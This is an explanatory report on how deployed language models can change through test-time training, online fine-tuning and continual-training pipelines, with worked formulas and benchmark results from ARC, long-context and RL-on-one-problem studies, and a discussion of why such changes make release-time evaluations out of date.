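# Capability change from test-time training and online weight updates during deployment

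## What does it mean for a released model's weights to keep changing?

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, and nearly everything it does depends on its weights, the numbers inside its neural network that training adjusts. When a company releases a model, it normally saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and serves that copy unchanged until the next version is ready. Some systems instead keep updating their weights after release, by training briefly on the problem they are given, adjusting to their users' reactions, or resuming training every few hours on records of live use. Researchers often group these practices under an older term, continual learning.

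Weight changes after release matter because developers rely on tests done at release. If the weights have since changed, those test results describe an earlier version of the model.

### How training changes a model

Given some text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2. Training needs a number for how bad that is. The usual choice, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token, here about 1.6; a probability of 1 would give a loss of zero. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which states for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. One gradient step moves each weight slightly the other way:

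θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, and η for a small number that sets the step size. After the step, "Canberra" might have a probability of 0.22. The model uses the same weights for all other text, so the step also changes what it would write about anything else, usually by tiny amounts. Over thousands of steps on narrow data, these changes can add up to catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses earlier abilities as it trains on new data.

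In supervised fine-tuning somebody supplies the right answers, and every token of an answer contributes its own term to the loss. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own attempts, something scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score may come from a person or from a verifier, a program that checks a solution automatically. Where neither is available, some methods use a pseudo-label, an answer that the model produces itself and then treats as correct. In a simple version of RL, the step for an attempt y at a problem x is proportional to

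(r − b) ∇ log p(y | x)

where r is the reward for that attempt and b is the average reward over a batch of attempts. Say the model writes eight programs and two of them pass their tests. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25, so each passing program gets a push of +0.75 and each failing one a push of −0.25. If all eight fail, every push is zero and the model learns nothing. RL of this plain sort can only work on problems that the model already solves now and then, a limit that supervised examples do not have.

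One offsetting advantage of RL is that it commonly uses on-policy data, meaning data produced by the checkpoint being trained, whereas supervised examples usually come from elsewhere. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, connects this difference to forgetting. It cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which forgetting depended on how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from their old values. Of the many ways to solve a new task, on-policy RL tended towards the one that moved these probabilities least, while supervised fine-tuning could move them arbitrarily far.

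Full fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. A layer's weights form a large matrix W, and the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter for it has 4,096 × 8 numbers in each of B and A, or roughly 65,500 in total, which is 0.4 per cent of the number in W. Engineers can train the adapter by supervised fine-tuning or by RL, and can undo the whole change by removing BA. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalistic account, likens an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook because it is easy to add but a poor way to make large changes in skill.

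### Three kinds of update

Test-time training updates some or all of a model's weights using the task, text or problem it is working on. A model reading a very long document can train on predicting the document's next tokens, which stores in its weights information that would not fit in its context window. A model working on a hard problem can make many attempts and train on their scores. The operator often discards the update after the task.

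Online fine-tuning means further training a model while it is in use, on feedback from its users or its environment. For example, a user's choice to accept one suggestion and reject another becomes a reward. A continual-training pipeline applies the same idea in production by repeatedly collecting usage data, retraining the model, testing the new checkpoint and redeploying it.

| Kind of update | What the model trains on | How long the change lasts | Who receives it |
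|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | The input itself, or the model's own attempts at the problem | Often only until the task ends | Whoever set the task |
| Online fine-tuning | Reactions of users, or results from the environment | Until later training overwrites it or the operator rolls it back | One user, if each has a separate adapter; otherwise everyone |
| Continual-training pipeline | Usage data pooled from many people | Carried forward, since each round usually starts from the last checkpoint | Everyone who uses the product |

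The two right-hand columns matter more than the names. A temporary update is discarded when the task ends, so its effect is limited to what a model can gain within that task, and any mistakes it introduces disappear too. Lasting updates can accumulate both gains and mistakes. Reach affects how much of what users receive a developer can test. When all users share one set of weights, the developer has one current model to test, though some users' reactions then change the model that others get. With a separate adapter for each user, the developer may have a million slightly different models, most of which only their owners will ever examine.

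### Other ways for a released system to learn

A system can also learn without changing its weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort systems by what changes as they adapt. In a frozen system nothing changes, so every query goes to the same model in the same state. At the first level, CL1, information builds up in the context window, the text a model can take into account at once, and is lost when the session ends. A chatbot that keeps to a user's correction for the rest of the conversation is an example of CL1. At CL2 the system writes to an external store that survives the session, such as a chatbot's memory feature or an agent's files of reusable skills. At CL3 the system's own parameters change in response to experience, and the changes persist. One product may combine several levels.

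They model a system's output to a query x as a draw from a distribution p(· | z, x), where z is the system's internal state. In a frozen system, z never changes, so the probability of each answer depends only on the query. In any other system, z depends on history, so two people who ask the same product the same question may get answers drawn from different distributions. They build on this to argue that evaluators should track how a system changes over time as well as its state at release.

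CL2 is easy to mistake for CL3 from the outside, because a chatbot can greet a returning user by name without any change to its weights. According to Transformer, Anthropic's Claude keeps such facts in a separate database and consults them much as it would an attached file. Emptying the database leaves the model unchanged. A person can also read the stored notes and delete one of them, which nobody can do with a lesson spread over billions of weights. According to Hou and colleagues, parameters generally give the most stable recall but take the most resources to update, while memory outside the model takes fewer resources to write and is easier to interpret.

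From here on, this report covers CL3 and also test-time updates that the operator discards. Pacchiardi and colleagues count a change as CL3 only if it persists across sessions, which excludes discarded updates. This report includes them because the model that answers is no longer the model that the developer tested.

CL3's other boundary is less sharp. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions from a developer and one-off fine-tuning by a customer, such as the LoRA training that Google offers for its Gemini models, because neither involves continuous and autonomous adaptation. A pipeline that ships a checkpoint several times a day could be seen as a rapid series of new versions. It belongs in CL3 because the retraining runs routinely on data from the product's use, without anyone deciding each time that the model needs a successor.

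### What an update can change

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensities. A capability is what the model can do when somebody prompts, equips and motivates it well. A propensity is what it tends to do, such as flatter, refuse or deceive.

Their example of a shifting propensity is a model that became more inclined to mention goblins after training that rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational personality. The model could presumably write about goblins before, and the training changed how often it did. A capability can also change alone. Suppose a coding model trains overnight on the manual for a new programming library. In the morning it can write programs that it couldn't write the day before, but it may be exactly as cautious, polite and ready to admit a mistake as it was.

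Test scores do not always distinguish a change in a model's abilities from a change in how it uses them. Hou and colleagues cite a study by Zheng and colleagues of models that seemed to forget old skills during fine-tuning. For part of the apparent loss, the models still had the knowledge but had stopped applying it to the task as before. Similarly, a rising score may mean only that a model has started using a skill it already had. Evaluators guard against this through elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or fine-tuning to try to draw out a model's full ability during a test. They also need to keep the available tools constant, because a model that gains permission to run code can do more than before even if its weights have not changed.

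### How to measure a gain

Suppose a team lets a model make 64 attempts at a problem, trains it on the results, and then reports that the model solves the problem. If the model had a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt before this training, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 64 was already 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96 per cent. With a verifier to identify a correct attempt, the frozen model would very likely have solved the problem without training.

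The trained model should therefore be compared with a matched-compute baseline, which is the same model with frozen weights and the same sampling budget. Hou and colleagues give the underlying principle that search, repeated sampling and similar techniques can improve the answer to one query without changing the system. The frozen model should also get whatever help the trained one had. If the training used a majority vote over the model's own answers as its pseudo-label, the fair comparison is with a majority vote by the frozen model. Gradient steps also take computing time, and a strict comparison would give the frozen model extra attempts that use the same amount of compute.

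The choice of test problems determines what kind of improvement is measured. Solving the same problem the model trained on is a real result, and it may be the only result that matters to someone with a single hard problem. But it does not show that the model has become better at mathematics. To show that, the team must test the model on problems kept out of training and also check unrelated skills, since an improvement in one skill may have come at the expense of another.

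A measured gain also needs a period attached to it. An improvement of two per cent means one thing after a day and quite another after six months, and the number of updates in between matters as much as the dates. The same goes for drift, the change in a model's capabilities or propensities since someone last assessed it. With S for the score on tasks outside the training data, the quantity of interest is

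gain over time T = S(θ_T) − S(θ_0)

where both models have the same tools and the same computing budget.

### Which systems update their weights from use

As of the end of 2026, the best-known models mostly stay fixed between releases, by their developers' accounts. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to a fixed snapshot whose weights Anthropic does not update, and an improved version gets a new ID. A thumbs-up in a chat window does not change the model's weights, although a developer may use such feedback to train a successor.

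Fixed weights do not quite guarantee fixed behaviour. Anthropic warns that changes to the software around a model, such as its safety classifiers or the code that samples its answers, occasionally produce minor differences. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records a more noticeable case. On 25 September 2026, the company fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised developers who rely on images to rerun their evaluations. Anyone measuring drift should therefore run the frozen copy alongside the updated one, on the same software, instead of relying on an earlier score.

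OpenAI also lets developers use a model name without fixing the version behind it. Developers can lock in a snapshot of many of its models to keep behaviour consistent, but OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes "chat-latest" as a pointer to a model used in ChatGPT that the company regularly updates. OpenAI replaced the snapshot behind it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, at intervals of six to nine weeks. The company does not say that these replacements learned from live use, and on the public evidence they are ordinary new versions released under the same name. Either way, a developer who tested chat-latest only in June would have out-of-date results.

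Composer, a model from the code editor company Cursor, is the clear public case of weights that change through use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cursor retrains the model on users' reactions and can ship a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

It is less clear whether the weights of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, keep changing after release. Musk announced in February 2026 that Grok 4.2 would improve every week from real-world use and user feedback, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog. Weekly improvement could come from retrained weights, rewritten instructions or better tools, and the announcement alone is not enough to tell which.

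## What does a model gain by training on the examples and text in front of it?

The mildest way to change a deployed model's weights is to train it on material the user has supplied, answer the user's question with the changed weights, and then restore the original ones. Researchers have tried this mainly on worked examples of a puzzle and on long documents. Accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles has more than doubled, while gains on familiar tasks have been smaller. A model that stores a long document in its weights can predict the text well but lose nearly every specific detail.

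### From three examples to 48 exercises

Most of the evidence about worked examples comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles described by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) in *ARC Prize 2024*. The solver sees a few demonstration pairs, with a median of three, each showing an input grid and the output grid that a rule produces from it. The solver then gets a new input and has two attempts at the exact output. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one in advance.

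Take an invented puzzle in which each coloured cell drops to the bottom of its column. A frozen model would read the three demonstration pairs in its context window and guess the output for the test input. Test-time training turns the pairs into exercises first:

1. Hold out one pair. Pairs A and B become the demonstrations, the input of C becomes the question, and the output of C is the known right answer. Any of the three pairs can be the one held out, which gives 3 exercises.
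2. Reorder the two remaining pairs. A can come before B or after it, which gives 6.
3. Turn and flip the grids. A square has eight symmetries: four rotations, counting the one that changes nothing, and four reflections. Applying one of them to every grid in an exercise makes another valid exercise, which gives 48.
4. Swap colours in the same way across all the grids of an exercise. Ten colours allow about 3.6 million permutations, so a system takes only a sample.
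5. Train a LoRA adapter on the exercises, with the loss taken on the output grids.
6. Show the model all three original pairs and the test input, record its answer, and discard the adapter.

In the rotated copies, the cells fall sideways or upwards, so memorising "down" would fail on most exercises. The model does better if it takes the direction from the demonstrations. The training never includes the correct output for the test input.

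Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, used this recipe with a richer set of transformations, at most 250 exercises per puzzle, and two passes through them. They first fine-tuned Meta's Llama models on artificial puzzles in the ARC format. Before this fine-tuning, the model solved none of the test puzzles. They also had the trained model answer several rotated and flipped copies of each puzzle, reversed the transformations on its answers, and chose the final answer by vote.

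### Results on puzzles and language tasks

Akyürek and colleagues tested the design on 80 public puzzles, using a Llama model with one billion parameters (weights). Test-time training raised its score from 5 to 29, the source of the paper's "up to 6×" figure. The paper prints both numbers as percentages, but elsewhere it treats 29 as a count of solved puzzles, which would be 36 per cent of 80. Either way, the sixfold ratio is calculated from a baseline of only about five solved puzzles.

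In the same trials, the model solved 16 fewer puzzles without the transformations, 11 fewer when it trained on each pair alone, with no demonstrations beside it, and 7 fewer when all the puzzles shared a single adapter. Training examples evidently work best when they have the same form as the test puzzle.

On all 400 public puzzles, test-time training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 18.3 to 47.1 per cent. The same procedure reached 53.0 per cent when it started from a model that Li and colleagues had prepared for BARC, a rival system. Combining it with BARC's program writer, which looks for code that reproduces the demonstrations, brought the score to 61.9 per cent according to the paper's text and 62.8 per cent according to its results table. The average person scores 60.2 per cent.

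The ensemble scored only 47.5 per cent on hidden puzzles, about fifteen points below its public score. Chollet and colleagues, who ran the contest, count a result as overfitted if the two scores differ by more than ten points. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden puzzles differ more from the training data than the public ones do. They also acknowledge that Llama's original training data may have included the public puzzles. That would inflate the scores both before and after test-time training, so it gives more reason to doubt the 53 per cent score than to doubt that the gain was large.

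A harder problem is that the 47.1 per cent includes the benefit of voting. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, come closer to isolating the effect of changing the weights, because they sampled two answers per puzzle both before and after training. On the 400 public puzzles, 64 training steps raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama from 14.9 to 40.9 per cent, and that of the 8-billion-parameter NeMo-Minitron from 18.3 to 44.5 per cent. Training averaged 51 seconds per puzzle on one consumer graphics card.

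Franzen and colleagues then raised the larger model's score from 44.5 to 71.6 per cent with no further training. They ran it on 16 transformed copies of each puzzle, searched systematically for likely output grids, and ranked the candidates. Each candidate's score is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to it across 16 transformed versions, so a grid that seems likely in only one version ranks low. Updating the weights accounted for about half of the whole rise from 18.3 to 71.6. But the researchers added the search to a model they had already trained, so their figures do not show how much it would have helped a model with frozen weights. The first comparison, between 18.3 and 44.5 per cent, matches the number of answers but not the computing time. With another 51 seconds to sample and rank, a frozen model might have closed some of that 26-point gap, although probably not all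 of it.

Akyürek and colleagues found a smaller gain on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly verbal tasks such as matching brackets, sorting words and recommending films. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama ten worked examples per task. With the examples in its prompt and its weights frozen, the model scored 50.5 per cent, up from 40.9 per cent with no examples. Training an adapter on shuffled hold-one-out exercises raised the score to 57.8 per cent, a gain of 7.3 points. Training on the ten questions and answers one by one gave only 51.5 per cent, one point more than with frozen weights.

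Results varied widely around that average. Accuracy rose by at least five points on nine tasks, and by 20 to 50 points on a few of those. It changed by less than two points on thirteen. The largest drop, from 85.7 to 80.4 per cent, was on evaluating Boolean expressions, which are strings of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not".

Researchers still use the puzzle recipe on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original set. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) trained an adapter on 128 transformed copies of each puzzle's demonstrations, which took between 193 and 870 seconds per puzzle. Their original 4-billion-parameter model averaged 29 per cent on hidden puzzles, and more fine-tuning before test-time training, along with better scheduling, raised the average to 33 per cent. Both figures include test-time training, so neither measures its effect. In a small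 direct comparison, the original model solved 2 of 18 public test inputs without test-time training and 3 with it. On 30 artificial puzzles, it solved 2 without and 6 with. These samples are too small to estimate the size of the gain, but they show no sign of a jump like the one on the first ARC.

### Training on the text being read

A model can train on a long document without demonstration pairs, because each token is the correct prediction for the text before it. The reason to do this is to save computation. Most language models use full attention, which compares each new token with all the earlier ones. This gives the model nearly perfect access to the text, but the computation per token grows as the text gets longer. Sliding-window attention needs less computation because it covers only the most recent tokens, but this makes older text hard to use.

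Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use the weights to keep some of the information that the window drops. They explain their method, TTT-E2E, with a toy model that has no attention and predicts each token only from the one before it. This model normally has no access to x₁ when it predicts x₃ from x₂. With test-time training, it first predicts x₂ from x₁ and takes a gradient step on the loss. The updated weights contain some information about x₁, and the model uses them to predict x₃.

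In the full method the attention window covers 8,000 tokens, and the model takes one step for every batch of b = 1,000 tokens it reads:

W_i = W_{i−1} − (η/b) Σ ∇ℓ_t(W_{i−1})

The sum runs over the tokens in batch i, and ℓ_t is the loss on token t. A text of 128,000 tokens thus produces 128 updates. They change only the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in the last quarter of the network's layers. MLPs process each position separately. Each of these layers also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned earlier.

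These updates form the inner loop. They work poorly on a model that nobody has prepared for them, because ordinary training looks for weights that predict well as they stand. Suppose one set of starting weights has an average loss of 3.0 on a book if nothing changes, and 2.9 if the inner loop runs. Another set has 3.1 unchanged and 2.7 with the inner loop. Ordinary training would settle on the first set, although the second is better for a model that will go on learning. Tandon and colleagues therefore add an outer loop before release. It runs the inner updates on each training text and adjusts the starting weights W₀ to lower

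L(W₀) = (1/T) Σ ℓ_t(W_{t−1})

where T is the number of tokens. (This is the version with one update per token.) Ordinary training would have ℓ_t(W₀) inside the sum. Since W_{t−1} is itself the result of gradient steps from W₀, the outer loop has to compute gradients of gradients. It made a great difference in the toy model. Inner updates alone barely improved on having no memory, while the two loops together nearly matched full attention.

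After release, only the inner loop runs. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a related design with the same division. Its slow weights stay fixed while the model processes a text. Its fast weights adapt to that text, then return to their learned starting values before the next text.

TTT-E2E needs a model built for the purpose. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, wanted something that engineers could add to an existing model. Each MLP ends in a matrix, W_down, that converts the MLP's internal activations z into its output. Their method leaves attention alone and updates this matrix after each chunk of text:

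W_down ← W_down + η Σ v_t z_tᵀ

Here v_t is a target vector computed from the tokens that follow position t. When similar activations recur, the added term pushes the output towards whatever came next the first time. If a contract gives a supplier's registered office as Leeds, and the words "registered office" appear again forty pages later, the update should make "Leeds" more likely. Under simplifying assumptions, Feng and colleagues prove that a next-token target has this effect, whereas the older practice of storing the current token has almost no effect on the prediction. Each update affects only later chunks, so no token can influence its own prediction. The method resets the matrix at the end of the document.

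### Loss, speed and recall on long texts

Tandon and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on 164 billion tokens and tested them on books. TTT-E2E had a slightly lower loss than full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, while other designs that use less compute fell behind as texts grew longer. It also processed a 128,000-token text 2.7 times as fast as full attention.

The improvement in loss is small. In a 760-million-parameter version tested at 8,000 tokens, loss fell from 2.827 to 2.805, so the typical probability the model gave the right token rose from 5.92 to 6.05 per cent.

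TTT-E2E was already ahead of the ordinary model within the first 1,000 tokens, before it had taken a gradient step, so not all of its gain comes from learning during the test. Up to that point the two models do the same computation and differ only in their weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that an ordinary model's weights have to suit every token in the window, while theirs only have to suit the present batch, because later updates will handle later text. If they are right, part of the benefit comes from starting with weights that were trained to be updated.

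Full attention performs much better when the task is to find one detail. In a "needle in a haystack" test, researchers hide a string in a long, unrelated passage and ask the model to retrieve it. The table compares the results for the easiest version, a hidden pass-key, with the share of the text that the 8,000-token attention window covers.

| Length of text (tokens) | Share inside the window | TTT-E2E finds the key | Full attention finds it |
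|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 6% | 99% |

TTT-E2E's success rate is almost exactly the chance that the key lies inside the window, so the weight updates seem to have kept nothing usable about keys outside it. Tandon and colleagues expected something like this, because the method compresses the text, and compression discards details that look irrelevant. The method would therefore work poorly for finding one clause in a long contract.

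TTT-E2E can also be slower to train. Its outer loop made it 3.4 times slower than full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length developers use for most training, though it was 1.2 times faster on texts of 128,000 tokens.

In-Place TTT can keep full attention, so it avoids this trade-off. Feng and colleagues gave two copies of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, the same further training on about 35 billion tokens, one with the method and one without. They compared the copies on RULER, a set of artificial retrieval and tracking tasks. The copy with the method scored slightly lower at 4,000 tokens (96.1 per cent against 96.6), but higher at 64,000 (78.7 against 74.3), 128,000 (77.0 against 74.8) and 256,000 (43.9 against 41.7), the last being twice the length of the longest text in its training. The method added negligible computation.

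Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) got a less favourable result in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* when they tried In-Place TTT on four released models. For each model, they gave every trained version the same amount of further training, and they averaged RULER scores over texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

| Model | As released | Further training only | With In-Place TTT | With Ouyang and colleagues' method |
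|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 71.4 |

In-Place TTT left all four models that Ouyang and colleagues tested worse than their released versions. In the three larger models, most of the drop came from the further training that prepares a model for In-Place TTT. This training lowered scores even without test-time updates, and the updates did not make up for that loss. Ouyang and colleagues trained on between 0.1 and 2 billion tokens, far fewer than Feng and colleagues' 35 billion, and did not test the lengths at which the earlier gains were largest, so the two papers' results are compatible.

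Ouyang and colleagues' own method stores a different target, the network's internal state at the next position, and fits the weight change to the prompt in one calculation before the model answers. Its average gains over the released models were 2.9 to 4.1 points. On 215 multiple-choice questions about real documents, it raised Llama from 25.6 to 31.2 per cent and Mistral from 26.5 to 30.2, or about twelve and eight more correct answers. Average scores on general knowledge and common sense changed by less than one point. The researchers also tried plain gradient steps on the prompt without any preparation. Three models improved by less than a point and Mistral lost 4.7, which is further evidence that the outer loop matters.

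### Why unfamiliar puzzles gain most

The frozen models in the puzzle experiments had the same demonstrations in their context windows, so the trained models did not do better because they had seen more examples. But engineers did help the trained models by rotating and recolouring the grids, which conveys the human knowledge that an ARC rule still holds after both operations. This help accounted for 16 of the 29 puzzles that Akyürek and colleagues' small model solved. The tasks in BIG-Bench Hard have no comparable transformation.

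The rest of the difference probably comes from how well the original weights already suit the task. Chollet and colleagues argue that a frozen network handles a new problem by relating it to problems from its training. If many of those were similar, a few examples in the prompt are enough to show what the user wants, and gradient steps add little. Each ARC puzzle has its own rule, so the frozen model starts from a low score. It may still have the skills a solution needs, such as recognising or moving objects, and a short burst of training can combine them for that puzzle. Franzen and colleagues' work on Sudoku fits this account. The rules of Sudoku never change, so they fine-tuned a model once, on 128,000 puzzles, and did no test-time training.

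It is less clear whether the model learns anything new in those 51 seconds. Franzen and colleagues think that models often have the abilities ARC requires but fail to use them reliably, in which case test-time training would largely draw out existing abilities. An experiment in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) rules out the possibility that the model merely gets used to the format. Training a fresh adapter on each puzzle's demonstrations raised accuracy, but the gain vanished when the researchers replaced the correct outputs with wrong ones that had the same structure. The adapter must therefore pick up something about the particular rule, though it may do so by selecting among skills the model already had. That would also fit the weak result on ARC-AGI-2, since 128 transformed copies of a few demonstrations can hardly supply a skill the model lacks entirely.

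Novelty does not explain every result. Akyürek and colleagues propose that tasks with a clear structure, such as matching brackets or ordering adjectives, gain most, and that tasks requiring step-by-step calculation gain little. But two of the four largest gains on BIG-Bench Hard were in choosing similar films and spotting humorous changes to names, neither of which has clear rules. The researchers leave open why some tasks gain more than others.

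How much an operator loses by discarding the adapter also depends on the task. *World-Time Compute* trained one adapter on up to 200 ARC puzzles and found that it helped little on other puzzles. A shared adapter improved results on BIG-Bench Hard, where practice at ordering five objects also helps with ordering three.

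## What does a model gain by practising on the very problem it must solve?

ARC demonstrations include their correct outputs, and a document supplies its own next tokens. An exam question or an open research problem has no such training targets, so a model can only train by RL on its own attempts, which can be scored by a vote among them or by a program that checks or measures each one. Models trained this way on a single problem have set records in mathematics and programming for a few hundred dollars per problem. But a frozen model that builds on its own best attempts comes closer to those records than the headline comparisons suggest.

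### Letting the majority set the reward

*TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains models on exam questions without the answer key. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions, and a program extracts the final answer from each. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Solutions that reach it get a reward of 1, the rest get 0, and the model trains on 32 of the 64.

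The simple RL rule subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. The algorithm that Zuo and colleagues used also divides by the standard deviation, as in the formula that Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTVS*, give for it:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + δ)

A_i is the advantage, which determines whether training makes attempt i more or less likely, and how strongly. δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model writes 16 solutions and 7 of them agree. The average reward is 7/16, or about 0.44, and the standard deviation is about 0.50. Each of the 7 gets an advantage of about +1.13, and each of the other 9 gets about −0.88. If only 4 agree, the advantages are about +1.73 and −0.58. If all 16 agree, every advantage is zero, so the model learns only from questions on which its answers differ.

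The method does not check whether the majority answer is correct, so it rewards mistakes when the majority is wrong. The rewards were still fairly accurate on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard questions from an American school competition. When training began, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 37 per cent of the questions, but 92 per cent of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. The model's wrong answers varied, so most of them differed from the majority answer and correctly received a reward of zero.

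The table shows the average accuracy (%) of a single answer before and after training. AMC is an easier mathematics competition, MATH-500 has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
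| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Part of this improvement probably comes from the model learning to finish its answers, rather than from better mathematics. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Before training, it scored 25.9 per cent on the easiest questions and 22.3 per cent on the hardest, a strangely small difference. It averaged 2,339 tokens on the easiest questions, out of a limit of 3,072. After training, it scored 71.2 per cent on those questions and averaged only 624 tokens. This pattern suggests that the untrained model was probably rambling or reaching the token limit before it stated an answer.

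Models that can already finish their answers gain less. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 60.5 to 80.5 per cent on MATH-500. When Bai and colleagues applied TTRL to the Instruct version, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, it rose from 70.4 to 77.6 per cent, so the two ended within three points of each other. Stronger models can still improve, however. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already had extensive training in long reasoning and was allowed outputs ten times as long, rose from 51.7 to 69.2 per cent on AIME.

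### Does it beat a vote by the frozen model?

Zuo and colleagues report that training made models more accurate than the vote that supplied their rewards. On every benchmark they tried, a single answer from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate on average than a 64-answer vote by the frozen model. On AMC, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average single-answer accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of the frozen model's 16-answer vote.

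The trained model's advantage over voting does not seem to come merely from making far more attempts. It went through the AIME questions 80 times, producing about 5,000 solutions per question. A frozen model would gain little from voting over that many solutions, because extra votes only make it more certain to choose the answer it already gives most often.

A model can outperform the majority vote it learns from. One reason is that the system takes a new vote at every step, so better answers lead to better pseudo-labels. Another is that training on some questions helps the model answer others. Zuo and colleagues found that training the 7-billion-parameter model on one benchmark raised its scores on the others. Learning from questions where the majority is right could therefore correct a wrong majority on other questions. TTRL trains on a whole benchmark at once, so a model practising on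 a single problem would not get this help.

Bai and colleagues increased the gain by giving the model more questions to practise on. The model reworded each question on which between 12.5 and 87.5 per cent of its answers agreed, and trained on the new versions too. Qwen3-4B averaged 31.7 per cent over the four benchmarks when frozen, 54.0 with TTRL and 61.5 with the rewordings. The corresponding figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were 39.5, 46.0 and 48.7.

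### Training for one record

An engineer who wants the fastest possible program has no use for a good average. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, designed a method for this situation and published it in January 2026. They call it TTT-Discover. It trains a LoRA adapter for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on one problem for 50 steps. In each step:

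1. The system picks eight solutions from an archive of earlier attempts.
2. The model writes 64 attempts from each of the eight, or 512 in all. An attempt consists of some reasoning followed by code.
3. A program tests every attempt and gives it a score, such as the inverse of its running time. Invalid attempts score zero.
4. The valid results go into the archive, and the adapter takes one gradient step.

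The choice in step 1 has to balance the best solutions so far against neglected ones that might lead further. Each solution s gets the value

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best score that any attempt starting from s has reached. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive. n(s) counts how often the system has built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of such expansions, and c sets the weight of exploration. A solution's priority falls as its n(s) grows, so the system eventually chooses others.

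Ordinary RL raises the expected reward, E[R]. TTT-Discover raises

J = log E[exp(βR)]

where β is a positive number. The exponential inflates high rewards, and the larger β is, the more the best attempt counts. The gradient gives each attempt the weight

w_i = exp(βR_i) / average of exp(βR_j)

and the push on that attempt is w_i − 1, before a small correction that keeps the model near its original behaviour. Take three attempts with rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and let β be 20. The weights are about 0.32, 0.32 and 2.36, so the best attempt holds almost four-fifths of the total although its reward is only a fifth higher.

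The effect on middling attempts is easier to see with rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Subtracting the average gives pushes of −0.1, 0 and +0.1, so training neither encourages nor discourages the middle attempt. With the exponential, the pushes are about −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so training now discourages the middle attempt too.

No single value of β works throughout training. A high value makes early training unstable, while a low value means the small differences between later solutions have little effect. The system therefore sets β separately for each starting solution.

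### TTT-Discover against 25,600 frozen samples

Yuksekgonul and colleagues report results for every problem they attempted. For most, they also drew 25,600 independent samples from the frozen model, as many attempts as the trained model had.

| Task | Best earlier result | Frozen model, 25,600 samples | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriMul kernel on H100 (microseconds, lower is better) | 1,371 (human) | 5,390 | 1,161 |
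| Erdős's overlap constant (lower) | 0.380924 (AI) | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50314 (AI) | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
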